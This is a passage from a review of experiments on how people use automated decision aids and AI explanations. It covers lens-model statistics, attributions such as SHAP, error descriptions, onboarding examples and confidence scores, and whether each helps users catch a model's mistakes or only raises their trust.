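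How they should compensate depends on what is wrong with the aid. The next table compares the example aid with one that has a different fault. Both do the same task, in which two unrelated cues are equally valid.

| The aid's fault | Matching | Consistency | Achievement | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right weights, but random errors | 1 | 0.71 | 0.60 | Give the aid less weight |
| No random errors, but ignores one of the cues | 0.71 | 1 | 0.60 | Add the missing cue |

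A user who knows only that the aid's achievement is 0.60 cannot tell whether it is missing a cue or failing at random. With only the weights, a user who already knew that both cues mattered could spot the missing cue, but the randomly failing aid would look perfect. A user who knows the task and has both the weights and the achievement can identify either fault.

This is a good reason to give users all the statistics, but doing so makes the experiment harder to interpret. In a companion chapter, *Trust, Automation, and Feedback* (2012), Seong, Bisantz and colleagues describe meta-information as covering both an automated judge's policies and its performance, which for a machine-learning model would be called weight information and error information. Comparing people who received both kinds with people who received neither cannot show which kind helped. Participants might have improved just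 by learning which aids were bad.

#### Giving the information in advance

The chapter proposes giving users such information as "feedforward", to guide judgements they have not yet made. Experimenters usually give cognitive feedback after a block of trials, because they can't describe a person's answers until they have collected them. An aid's answers can be collected before any user sees it, so its statistics can be ready on the first day. Users then don't have to work out the aid's quality from a long series of noisy outcomes.

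Somebody must still test the aid on cases with known answers, and a small test gives only a rough estimate of its achievement. If achievement is 0.60 on 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.75. With 500 cases, it runs from about 0.54 to 0.65. Test statistics can also mislead users if the aid later develops a fault. A user who has read that the aid is excellent might take longer to notice the fault than someone who has read nothing, so the designer would need to keep testing the aid.

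### Judging alone, judging with the aid and predicting the aid

A user who does well with an aid may have copied it or learned the task from it. Bass and Pritchett designed human-automated judge learning to separate these possibilities. Their method has three phases:

1. The person judges cases alone.
2. The person judges each case, sees the aid's judgement, and then gives a final judgement.
3. The person predicts what the aid's judgement will be.

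Bass and Pritchett tried their method on a simplified air traffic task, in which participants judged how likely two aircraft were to come too close to each other. Suppose that in the second phase a participant first answers 30%, the aid estimates 80%, and the participant's final answer is 60%. Bass and Pritchett call the 50-point gap between the first two numbers conflict, and the participant's 30-point move towards the aid compromise. If the participant later starts answering 60% or 70% on similar cases before seeing the aid's estimate, they call that adaptation. The lens model measures these relations as correlations over many cases.

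The difference between compromise and adaptation matters for training because a person who only compromises will go back to 30% when the aid is switched off, while a person who has adapted will keep the new way of judging. Neither is good in itself, since a person can adapt to an aid's mistakes.

Bass and Pritchett varied whether participants' data contained sensor noise during training and whether the display showed the aid's judgement strategy or only its output. Each of the four groups had a different combination.

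Bass and Pritchett (2002) report in *Human-Automated Judgment Learning*, an early account of the method, that participants tended to compromise with the aid over time. Men had judged better than women before the aid's output was available, and the output eliminated the difference. Caplin and colleagues later found, similarly, that an AI's predictions narrowed the gap between more and less accurate people. Shared advice can reduce differences between people even if none of them learns anything, since they all move towards the same answers.

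In the fuller 2008 analysis, displaying the strategy affected both conflict and compromise. Weight information therefore changed how people dealt with the aid, but this does not establish that it helped them. People who see a strategy might disagree with the aid less because they recognise that its rule is better than theirs, or because an explicit rule looks authoritative. Only the first reason would make them better at noticing when the aid is wrong. Participants in the same analysis also learned from the aid over time.

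#### Predicting an aid without understanding it

People who judged well alone were also better at predicting the aid, but they may not have understood it better. They could have assumed that it would agree with them. Suppose an aid has an achievement of 0.9 and its judgements are related to the participants' only because both follow the truth. The correlation between a participant's judgements and the aid's is then the product of their achievements. If participants who know nothing about the aid give their own answers as predictions of its answers, those predictions will correlate 0.72 with its output for a participant with an achievement of 0.8, and 0.45 for one with an achievement of 0.5.

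The 2002 results suggest that some participants did something like this, because they overestimated how close their judgements were to the aid's. To test whether users understand a predictor, a trainer should therefore have them both predict its output and give their own answers on the same cases. Users have learned about the predictor only if their predictions are closer to its output than their own answers are. The most informative cases are those on which the user and the predictor usually disagree, because a user who assumes agreement will predict the wrong output.

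#### Finding where a person and an aid differ

The lens model can also help a designer decide what to show. In *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms*, Bisantz and Pritchett used the n-system lens model to reanalyse an earlier study of aircraft collision detection. They found the same main effects as the original analysis of variance. They also identified which information people relied on, how displays changed this, and how people's judgements resembled or differed from those of several possible alerting algorithms.

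For example, suppose pilots judge danger mainly by how close another aircraft is, while an algorithm projects how close it will come. They will agree about a nearby aircraft that is approaching, but disagree about one that is nearby and moving away. By comparing the cues each relies on, a designer could see the need to display the projected distance, or to train pilots on aircraft that are close but departing. The reanalysis is evidence about how to find such a mismatch, but it did not test whether the display or training would correct it.

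### The aid's strategy or the noise in its data

*The Effect of Information Analysis Automation Display Content on Human Judgment Performance* (Bass, Baumgart and Shepley, 2013) came closest to directly testing weights against sources of error. Its 32 participants judged the probability that aircraft would come into conflict, again in a simplified task. The participants and the aid used the same noisy sensor data, so their errors could be related, unlike those in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments.

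The experiment compared a display of the aid's probability alone with displays that added its strategy, information about the task environment, or both. The environmental information showed how variable the cues were. Achievement improved significantly with every display after people had seen the aid's information, but some of that improvement could have come from practice, since they made the unaided judgements first. Participants who could see the variability of the cues had significantly higher achievement with the aid than those who saw only its probability.

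#### Why information about noise can help

Suppose two aircraft are in conflict if they pass within 5 miles of each other. An aid estimates the passing distance from radar data and converts it into a probability, always assuming that its estimate has a typical error of 2 miles. In fact, the typical error varies from case to case. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true probabilities are these:

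| Estimated passing distance | Typical error of 1 mile | Typical error of 2 miles, as the aid assumes | Typical error of 4 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 miles | 98% | 84% | 67% |
| 7 miles | 2% | 16% | 31% |

When the data are unusually noisy, the aid's probabilities are too extreme. It will give 84% where it should give 67%, or 16% where it should give 31%. A user who can see the noise knows that the correction is always towards the middle, whereas the doctor estimating the severity of an illness could not tell from a typical error which way to adjust.

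The correction also differs from case to case, which may explain why the display improved achievement. A uniform change in certainty would not have done so, so participants who saw the variability must have changed some judgements relative to others. Most of the confidence training described earlier did not have this effect.

In principle, a user also needs to know the aid's strategy. If the aid already takes the extra noise into account, its 67% is correct, and a user who moves it further towards the middle makes it worse. But knowing the strategy is not enough, because knowing that the aid always assumes an error of 2 miles helps only a user who can tell when the real error is different.

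| Display | Kind of information added | What the user still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Probability alone | None | How the aid judges, and how noisy the data are |
| Probability and strategy | Weight information | How noisy the data are |
| Probability and variability | Task information | Whether the aid has already allowed for the noise |
| All three | Weight and task information | Whether the aid has other faults |

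Bass and colleagues' participants benefited from information about variability, even though the information was incomplete by this reasoning. They may have guessed correctly how the aid treated noise. They may also have used the information to improve their own judgement of the aircraft rather than to correct the aid's judgement.

#### How close this comes to weights against errors

The strategy display matches weight information well, since it showed how the aid reached its judgements. The variability display matches error information less well, because it showed a cause of the aid's errors without recording the errors themselves. A participant could learn from it that a case was risky, but not how often the aid failed on such cases.

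Information about sensor noise has a practical advantage, because a designer can measure the noise without knowing whether any aircraft later came into conflict. But it would not reveal a mistake in the aid's formula, whereas an error table could, even if nobody knew the cause. The result supports telling users about conditions that make a prediction unreliable, although the experiment did not test telling them error rates. It also agrees with the finding of Balzer and colleagues that task information was the useful part of cognitive feedback.

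It also does not show that variability information is better than strategy information. Bass and colleagues emphasise the contrast between variability information and the bare probability. Ranking the two kinds of information would require a direct comparison of the groups that received each.

With 32 participants, such a comparison would have little power. If they were divided equally among the four displays, each group had eight people. A simple comparison of two groups of eight has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations, and two groups of 16 give the same chance of detecting a difference of about one. Strategy information could therefore have had a substantial benefit without producing a significant result. Significant effects in small samples also tend to be overestimates. With eight people per group, the observed difference must exceed about 1.1 standard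 deviations to be significant, so the benefit of showing variability may be smaller than it appeared.

### Reasons for a prediction and confidence in it

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (2024) reports a later experiment with another simple aid, and its title gives the main result. Participants managed uninhabited vehicles with an automated Recommender that compared two plans. The high-transparency display showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each capability. Bar graphs showed how it had calculated each score, including how much it had added or subtracted for each relevant environmental factor. The confidence display showed the Recommender's confidence level for its recommendation.

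The transparency display combined the aid's weights and calculation with the conditions of the particular case, much as Bass and colleagues' fullest display did. This result therefore does not by itself show that weights are more useful than errors, which would be the reverse of what Bass and colleagues' results might suggest. Participants who saw the display could judge whether a single adjustment was reasonable, whereas a report that the Recommender is highly confident gives them nothing comparable to check. Bartlett and McCarley's participants also did no better when the aid gave a number for the strength of its evidence.

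None of these experiments compared a group shown only an aid's weights with a group shown only a record of its errors. They also used simple aids in tasks the experimenters had built, so a strategy display could describe exactly what the aid did. An explanation of a neural network is usually approximate, so users who find a fault in it cannot be sure whether the fault comes from the network or the explanation.

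## Experiments that showed users how a model weighs its inputs

The aids in the aircraft experiments followed rules simple enough to describe exactly, and so do some machine-learning models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a model that estimated New York apartment prices by adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Neural networks and random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, have no rule short enough to display. Designers usually explain these models one prediction at a time, using a feature attribution, which shows how much each input raised or lowered that prediction.

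### The whole rule and the single case

The table shows both kinds of weight information for an apartment that the experimenters tested people on, which has one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The table assumes that the apartment model also subtracts a constant $250,000 and that the average apartment has two bathrooms and 1,000 square feet, but these figures are invented.

| | Whole rule | Attribution for this apartment |
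|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −$250,000 | $1,450,000 (the prediction for an average apartment) |
| Three bathrooms | 3 × $350,000 = $1,050,000 | +$350,000 |
| 726 square feet | 726 × $1,000 = $726,000 | −$274,000 |
| Prediction | $1,526,000 | $1,526,000 |

For a linear model, the attribution to an input is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, $w_j(x_j-\bar x_j)$. A user can work out the prediction for any apartment from the whole rule, while the attribution covers only this one. Both describe the model exactly, but its prediction here is much too high because few buyers would pay $700,000 for a second and third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment.

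Attributions for complex models are harder to read correctly. One common method, LIME, fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions for similar cases, so the weights it shows are approximate. Another, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total among its contributors. The calculation adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each input makes to the prediction.

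Suppose a complex model adds $300,000 for a second bathroom, but only if there is also a second bedroom. It then predicts $300,000 more for a two-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment than for a one-bedroom, one-bathroom one. Whichever feature is added second gets the full $300,000, so averaging over both orders attributes $150,000 to each. These attributions sum to the correct total but don't show that the increase requires both features. A user could easily conclude that the prediction would fall by $150,000 without the second bathroom, when it would fall by $300,000.

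Supporters of showing users a model's weights argue that this reveals which inputs the model leaves out and lets users foresee its mistakes when conditions change. For example, if a new railway line makes distance from the subway unimportant, a user who knows that the model lowers prices for distance can tell that it will now undervalue apartments far from the subway. Critics reply that the extra numbers overload people and that an explanation makes a model look competent whether or not it is. Weights also don't show how often the model is right.

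### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. In the first, they divided 1,250 people into five roughly equal groups. Four groups had help from a model, which used either two or eight inputs and whose weights were either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for all but one apartment, so the groups with a model differed almost only in how the experimenters presented it.

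Participants practised on ten apartments and saw the sale price after each. In the test, they guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two of the 12 test apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, so the model's predictions were far too high. The second experiment repeated the first with prices reduced to typical American levels. The third collected people's own estimates before they learned about the model, and the fourth tested a warning about unusual apartments.

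The table shows how visible weights affected each of the three outcomes the experimenters measured. Effect sizes are in standard deviations and are rough estimates calculated from the reported test statistics.

| Experiment | Predicting the model (two visible weights against all other displays) | Following it on ordinary apartments (two visible weights against eight hidden) | Correcting its price for the three-bathroom apartment (visible weights against hidden) |
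|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better, by 0.9 | No significant difference | Worse, by 0.2 |
| 2 | Better, by 1.0 | No significant difference | Worse, by 0.3 |
| 3 | Not measured | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | Not measured | Not compared | Worse, by 0.4 |
| 4, with a warning | Not measured | Not compared | No significant difference |

People who could see two weights were much better at predicting the model's output, but visible weights made people worse at correcting its mistakes. A user can predict the output by knowing only the model's rule, but to catch a mistake they also need an independent idea of the right answer and must notice that the model's answer conflicts with it. The screen already shows the prediction, so being able to calculate it doesn't by itself help the user catch mistakes. A good score on a quiz about how a model works is therefore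 poor evidence that someone is ready to supervise it.

Being able to predict a model is still useful when people have to act without it. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who could see the two-input model's weights gave initial estimates that were closer to its predictions, even though they had not yet seen those predictions. They had apparently learned its rule from earlier apartments, which Bass and Pritchett called adaptation. This helps on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants, but hurts on apartments the model gets wrong.

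On ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one, but less accurate than the model itself. In the first experiment, people who saw a model with two visible weights reported more confidence in it than people who saw one with eight hidden weights, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it more closely. The second experiment did not replicate the difference in confidence. On the one unusual apartment with a real sale price, people with a model were less accurate than people without one, and those who saw the weights were the least accurate.

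#### Was the problem overload?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. They also considered anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, participants could see their guess of the model's prediction while they made their final estimate. People who saw the weights had guessed the prediction accurately, so the number in front of them was too high. People who didn't see the weights had wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd combination of rooms, so their guesses were lower and happened to be closer to a sensible price.

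The fourth experiment removed the guessing, and people with visible weights still corrected the model less, so the harm can occur without anchoring on a guess. Some of the experiment's 800 participants saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved people's estimates overall, and for the apartment with 726 square feet it eliminated the harm from visible weights. For a second apartment, with the same rooms in only 350 square feet, the same rough calculation shows the harm falling from about 0.35 standard deviations to 0.16, a drop that could be due to chance. The results fit the overload account but don't establish it, since nobody measured where participants looked.

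The third experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why it found no harm. Its participants had estimated all 12 prices before they saw the model, and may already have noticed the odd apartments. Asking users for their own judgement first, as many studies of reliance already do, might therefore help. But the third experiment also had shorter training than the first two and showed participants their original estimates during the final round, so the order of judgements may not fully explain the result.

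Some of the harm came from the amount of information. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worse at predicting the model's output than the other groups with a model, followed it less closely and made larger errors on ordinary apartments. The experimenters had not planned this comparison. They suggest the eight-input model's negative weight for the total number of rooms as another possible cause. The weight was negative because the number of rooms is correlated with the number of bedrooms, but a participant could reasonably have taken it for a mistake.

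#### Who can use the weights

The best evidence in these experiments for showing weights is the experimenters' own use of them. They saw that the model gave each bathroom a weight of $350,000, realised that it would overvalue an apartment with many bathrooms and few bedrooms, and designed the test apartments accordingly. They say this would have been harder with a model they could not inspect. Weights can therefore help people foresee a model's errors, at least if they understand regression and have time to look. Participants had the same weight on screen while pricing apartments, but on average it did not help them.

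None of the four experiments changed the housing market after people had learned the model, so they did not test whether users could adjust to a change like the new railway line. The unusual apartments came close to such a test, because the model's weights did not work well for them. Before a model goes into use, an employer could have specialists study its weights and write a warning for ordinary users about the cases where the weights work poorly. In the fourth experiment, participants who received a warning did well without having to find the problem themselves.

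### When the user knows something the model does not

The two-input model also left out six facts that participants could see, so people who saw its weights could tell what was missing. This did not help them, probably because those facts added almost nothing on ordinary apartments, and the two models were nearly equally accurate. As in the three-cue example, people can see that a model omits an input without knowing whether the input matters. The experimenters note that people might have viewed the two-input model differently if they had known the other facts would not improve it.

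Showing users which inputs a model uses can help more when they have valuable information that the model lacks. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) describes how people often waste this private information. They tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm about the same weight whether or not they have private information.

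Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 for each of two products. A manager knows that the first will be on promotion, which will add 40 sales, and knows nothing special about the second. She forecasts 130 and 80, and actual sales are 140 and 100.

| | First product (promotion) | Second product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's prediction | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own forecast | 130 | 80 |
| Average of the two | 115 | 90 |
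| Algorithm's prediction plus private information | 140 | 100 |
| Actual sales | 140 | 100 |

By averaging, the manager gives the algorithm too much weight for the first product and too little for the second. A different fixed weight would reduce one error and increase the other. She does better if, like the doctor in the three-cue example, she keeps the algorithm's prediction and adjusts it only for information it left out. To do that, she has to know whether the algorithm has already accounted for the promotion.

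In the first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to average its predictions with their own, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In the second, participants saw which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, and this reduced the error by 25%. In the third, Balakrishnan and colleagues encouraged people to stop averaging and use only their private information to adjust the algorithm's prediction, which reduced the error by 34%.

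This strongly supports telling users what a model leaves out. It gives less support for showing them the weights, because a list of inputs alone produced a large improvement. Telling users what is left out also assumes that they know roughly how much their private information should change the prediction. If a manager thinks a promotion will add 100 sales but it adds far fewer, adding 100 to the prediction could make it worse.

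The benefit depends on whether users have something to add to the model's prediction. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants priced houses with the help of an AI and one of several types of explanation. They either followed the AI's prediction or gave their own. On some trials, the experimenters hid three of the ten facts about the house. Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI, and errors tended to be larger when facts were hidden. The first comparison may exaggerate how much self-reliance increased errors, since participants chose when to overrule the AI and could have done so on houses that were especially hard to price.

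### More confidence without better decisions

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested explanations based on Shapley values, which attribute a complex model's prediction to its inputs, in 3,735 decisions by analysts. The explanations consistently made the analysts more confident but did not improve their performance.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a prediction from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which a panel was missing from a grid of shapes. For each puzzle, the students chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 each time.

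| Stage | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's prediction made the students more accurate, but the explanation only made them more confident. When the AI was wrong and the student had initially disagreed with it, 34% of the students' answers were correct both before and after the explanation, so the explanation did not help them catch mistakes. In half of the experiment, the explanation was a heatmap of the pixels that most affected a neural network's answer. The experimenters made it by covering small squares of each image in turn and measuring how much the network's score changed. In the other half, the explanation was a written argument from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a large language model, so only part of the experiment tested the effect of showing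 users how a model weighs its inputs. With 27 students, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement.

#### Do attributions make people abandon correct judgements?

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. After each judgement, participants saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half of them also saw a SHAP attribution for a few of the car's features. The AI was a random forest that had been right 98% of the time, but the experimenters altered some of the input data so that it was right on only half the cars. Participants got no feedback on their performance.

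Out of 12 cars, people on average gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer on 1 and used the AI's help to correct a wrong answer on 0.6. The AI therefore left each person with about 0.4 fewer correct answers.

The paper's main result is a statistical model of why this happened. People who rated the AI as more transparent also rated it as more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both ratings were associated with abandoning more correct answers. Once the model controlled for these two ratings, people who found the AI more transparent abandoned fewer correct answers. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people catch errors but also make them too trusting, and that the second effect partly cancels the first.

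The effect of the attributions is much less clear. The correlation between seeing them and abandoning correct answers was 0.105, or about 0.3 extra abandoned answers in 12. With 200 people, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in seven. The experimenters assigned the attributions at random, but the ratings of transparency, trust and responsibility came from a survey participants took after the task. Someone who had just followed the AI several times might describe it as competent and transparent to justify having done so. The experiment therefore suggests how attributions could cause over-reliance, but does not establish that they did.

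One experiment illustrates that an attribution doesn't show how accurate a model is. The AI was no better than a coin toss, and people who saw attributions trusted it about as much as people who didn't (the correlation between seeing attributions and trust was 0.097). An attribution for a wrong answer looks much like one for a right answer unless the user can recognise a bad reason.

In a larger medical experiment, reported in *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 medical students, who were paid for accuracy. Adding explanations to the AI's advice raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

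If an AI is right on a fraction *a* of cases, and these effects stay the same, explanations change overall accuracy by

$$4.3a-4.6(1-a)=8.9a-4.6$$

percentage points. This is positive when the AI is right on more than about 52% of cases. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, explanations would add 2.5 points. An experiment that reported only overall accuracy would then look like a success for explanations, although the students had become worse at rejecting bad advice. A designer could get much the same result by persuading people to follow the AI more often.

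*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the wider evidence on reliance as mixed. Several studies found that explanations increased reliance whether or not the AI was correct, while others found that they reduced over-reliance and improved decisions. The paper notes that an attribution can help only if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning and people understand it. Accuracy and simplicity were not enough in the case of the three-bathroom apartment, where an accurate, simple account of the model's weights did not help people correct the model.

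### Explanations that people can check

Some explanations help people catch errors, though this appears to depend on the task. Cohen and colleagues ran a second puzzle experiment with 100 students, in five groups of 20. One group worked alone, one saw only the AI's prediction, and the other three also saw a heatmap, a written argument or the AI's probability for each possible answer. The experimenters chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten. Students working alone got 25% right, and the groups with AI help got between 53% and 61%. The differences among those four groups were not statistically significant.

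The third experiment had 80 students in four groups. It used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with predictions from ChatGPT-5. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten.

| What students saw with the prediction | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
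| The AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An argument written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An argument written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the AI's own arguments were the only group to score higher than the AI's 60%. They agreed with it more when it was right and corrected it more when it was wrong, so they had not simply become more trusting. They still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

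A written argument about an LSAT question contains task information, because it makes claims about the question that the student can check against the text. An attribution such as a heatmap shows which parts of a picture affected the network's answer, but not why they should. Task information cannot fully explain the result, though, because students could also check the experts' arguments and gained much less from them.

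The two tasks also used different models, explanations and probabilities, so the experiments don't show that verbal reasoning itself made the difference. Putting an explanation into words is evidently not enough to make it useful. On the puzzles, users corrected the AI's errors least often when they saw its written arguments (16%, against 38% when they saw probabilities), although this difference could have been due to chance.

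Examples are another kind of explanation that people can check. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and colleagues that compared feature highlighting with showing people similar cases. One used a random forest on tabular data, and the other used a simple text classifier. Similar cases were the only explanation that improved overall performance in either experiment. With highlighting, people did worse than with no explanation on the tabular data and better on the text, but the improvement on the text was not reliable. If the similar cases come with their true outcomes, a user can see whether the model's answer fits those outcomes. This gives the user a little information about the model's errors, but two or three cases are far too few to estimate how often it fails.

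## Experiments that taught users where a model errs

A model's developers have usually tested it on many cases with known answers, and they can tell users what they found in more or less detail. The table gives invented examples for the doctor in the blood laboratory.

| Error information | Example | What the doctor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | "Right on 94 cells in 100" | Decide how far to rely on the model in general |
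| Description of failures | "Right on only 80 in 100 when the image is blurred" | Examine blurred cells more carefully |
| Worked example | A blurred cell that the model got wrong, with its true type | Recognise similar cells, if she draws the right lesson |
| Confidence score | "62% sure about this cell" | See which predictions are most likely to be wrong |

With a description, the doctor has to recognise the kind of cell herself. A confidence score saves her that work but gives no reason, and it can be high on a wrong answer if the model has learned something false.

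### An overall figure, or a reason for the errors

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted.

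Explaining why an aid makes errors can lead users to rely on it more, much as a favourable accuracy figure can. Users who learn that an aid sometimes mistakes shadows for people could check the picture for shadows whenever it reports a soldier. But they could also decide that its mistakes are understandable and follow it more often, whether or not the picture contains shadows.

### Descriptions of failures

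Bansal and colleagues (2019) studied what makes a model's errors easy to learn. Participants accepted or overrode a simulated AI's recommendations, and had to work out from experience when it failed. They did better when a rule with few conditions described the errors, and when the AI failed consistently under those conditions. For example, "wrong on blurred images" is easier to learn than "wrong on blurred images of large cells with pale staining". It is also easier to learn that a model fails on blurred images if it fails on all of them rather than half.

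Designers can also tell users directly where a model errs. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested "behaviour descriptions", statements of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases, with 225 participants in tasks involving fake reviews, satellite images and birds. The descriptions could raise the joint accuracy of person and AI by helping people notice more of the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate. For example, a doctor who knows that a model's mistakes are mostly on blurred images has a good reason to stop second-guessing it on clear ones.

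Real models often fail in ways no short description captures. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, used a random forest that predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000 and was right 80% of the time. To find out where it failed, they trained a decision tree to predict from the same facts whether the forest would be right. The best tree they could build had 517 nodes, far too many to show anyone. On data with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, it was correct 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

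Even a weak guide like this could help. If the tree were equally good at spotting right and wrong predictions, it would flag about 40% of cases, and the forest would be right on 67% of those and 89% of the rest. People working alone on this task were right 78% of the time. If they did equally well on the flagged cases, they could reach 84% overall by judging those themselves and accepting the forest's answer on the others. This estimate is optimistic, because the cases a model gets wrong are often hard for people too.

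### Examples of failures

Trainers can also let people experience an automated system's failures. In an experiment by Bahner and colleagues (2008), 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some experienced rare failures of the aid during training, while others only heard that failures could occur. Those who had experienced failures went on to check more of the information they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses. The participants who followed a false diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least.

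This training taught people to check diagnoses against the evidence, but not which diagnoses to suspect. Checking is useful when the evidence is available and there is time to look at it.

#### Choosing which examples to teach

Mozannar and colleagues (2022) proposed an algorithm for choosing training examples when a trainer has time for only a few. It determines when a person should defer, or leave the answer to the model.

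1. Collect cases for which the true answer, the model's answer and people's own answers are known, and mark each case according to whether deferring would pay.
2. For each possible teaching example, find the surrounding region of similar cases, and calculate how much accuracy would improve if the person applied the lesson of that example to the whole region.
3. Choose the example with the largest improvement, assume the person has learned it, and repeat.
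4. Test the person on each chosen example before revealing the right answer, then have them put the lesson into words as a rule.

The table measures gains relative to a doctor who defers to the model on every cell. Each gain is the region's share of all cells multiplied by the doctor's advantage over the model in that region.

| Region | Share of cells | Doctor right | Model right | Gain from teaching it |
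|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred images | 10% | 80% | 60% | 2.0 points |
| Overlapping cells | 15% | 75% | 70% | 0.75 points |
| Heavy staining | 5% | 85% | 75% | 0.5 points |
| Everything else | 70% | 70% | 96% | none |

The algorithm would teach blurred images first and overlapping cells second. A trainer who ranked regions only by the doctor's advantage would put heavy staining second, although it is too rare to matter as much as overlapping cells. To choose the order, the trainer needs to know both where the model errs and how well the doctor does on the same cells.

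The method relies on people generalising from an example to the same cases that the algorithm counts as similar. A doctor who sees one blurred cell might decide that the problem is its size rather than the blur. Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on online workers doing a question-answering task, and performance improved among those who drew the right lessons. This is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups, since the workers who understood the lessons may have been more capable or more careful to begin with.

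#### Examples and warnings before the first case

An introduction to a system, or onboarding, can include both examples and warnings. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested five introductions to an AI that assesses skin lesions, using a representative sample of 418 people in the UK. Participants saw one of the following:

- no examples;
- examples of confident predictions;
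- examples of unconfident predictions;
- one example of each;
- one example of each, and a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture slightly could greatly change the prediction.

Participants then looked at 15 lesions. For each, the screen showed the AI's melanoma score, a heatmap, and a reliability score based on how closely the picture resembled the AI's training data. They rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates.

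Only the introduction with the demonstration reliably changed these ratings compared with the one without examples. It did not reliably change scores on a general trust questionnaire. Whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions did not matter. The demonstration group did not differ reliably from the group that saw the same two kinds of example without the demonstration, so the experiment does not show that the demonstration itself caused the effect.

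Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of lesions, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched the AI's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. Much of this gap may come from how the match was measured. If every participant rated their trust in every prediction at 70%, people whose AI was right on 60% of cases would be 10 points off, and people whose AI was right on 87% would be 17 points off. The set would then explain all the variation, even though nobody had noticed how accurate the AI was. In the trust ratings, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction added 5.4%.

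Participants also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. They never saw the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. They rated the predictions but did not have to accept or reject them, so it is unclear whether any introduction would have changed a decision.

### A confidence score on each prediction

Most classifiers already produce a probability for each answer, so designers can show a confidence score with very little effort. People do respond to these scores. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering, participants saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on 10 of the puzzles. People in a pilot study had been right on about 26% without help.

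The experimenters called the confidence "calibrated" when it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, and "miscalibrated" when it was the other way round. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the 8 calibrated puzzles, but by only 2 points on the 7 miscalibrated ones. Participants often followed wrong answers given with high confidence and rejected right ones given with low confidence.

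Fregosi and colleagues present this as evidence for calibrated scores, but calibration is a property of a whole set of predictions, and every participant saw the same 20. A well-calibrated model also gives some wrong answers with high confidence. The experiment shows more clearly how readily people believe a label. The high and low labels were correct about the model's answer on only 8 of 15 puzzles, barely better than chance, and people still relied on them to decide whose answer to use. The puzzles also came in a fixed order and differed between the two kinds, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

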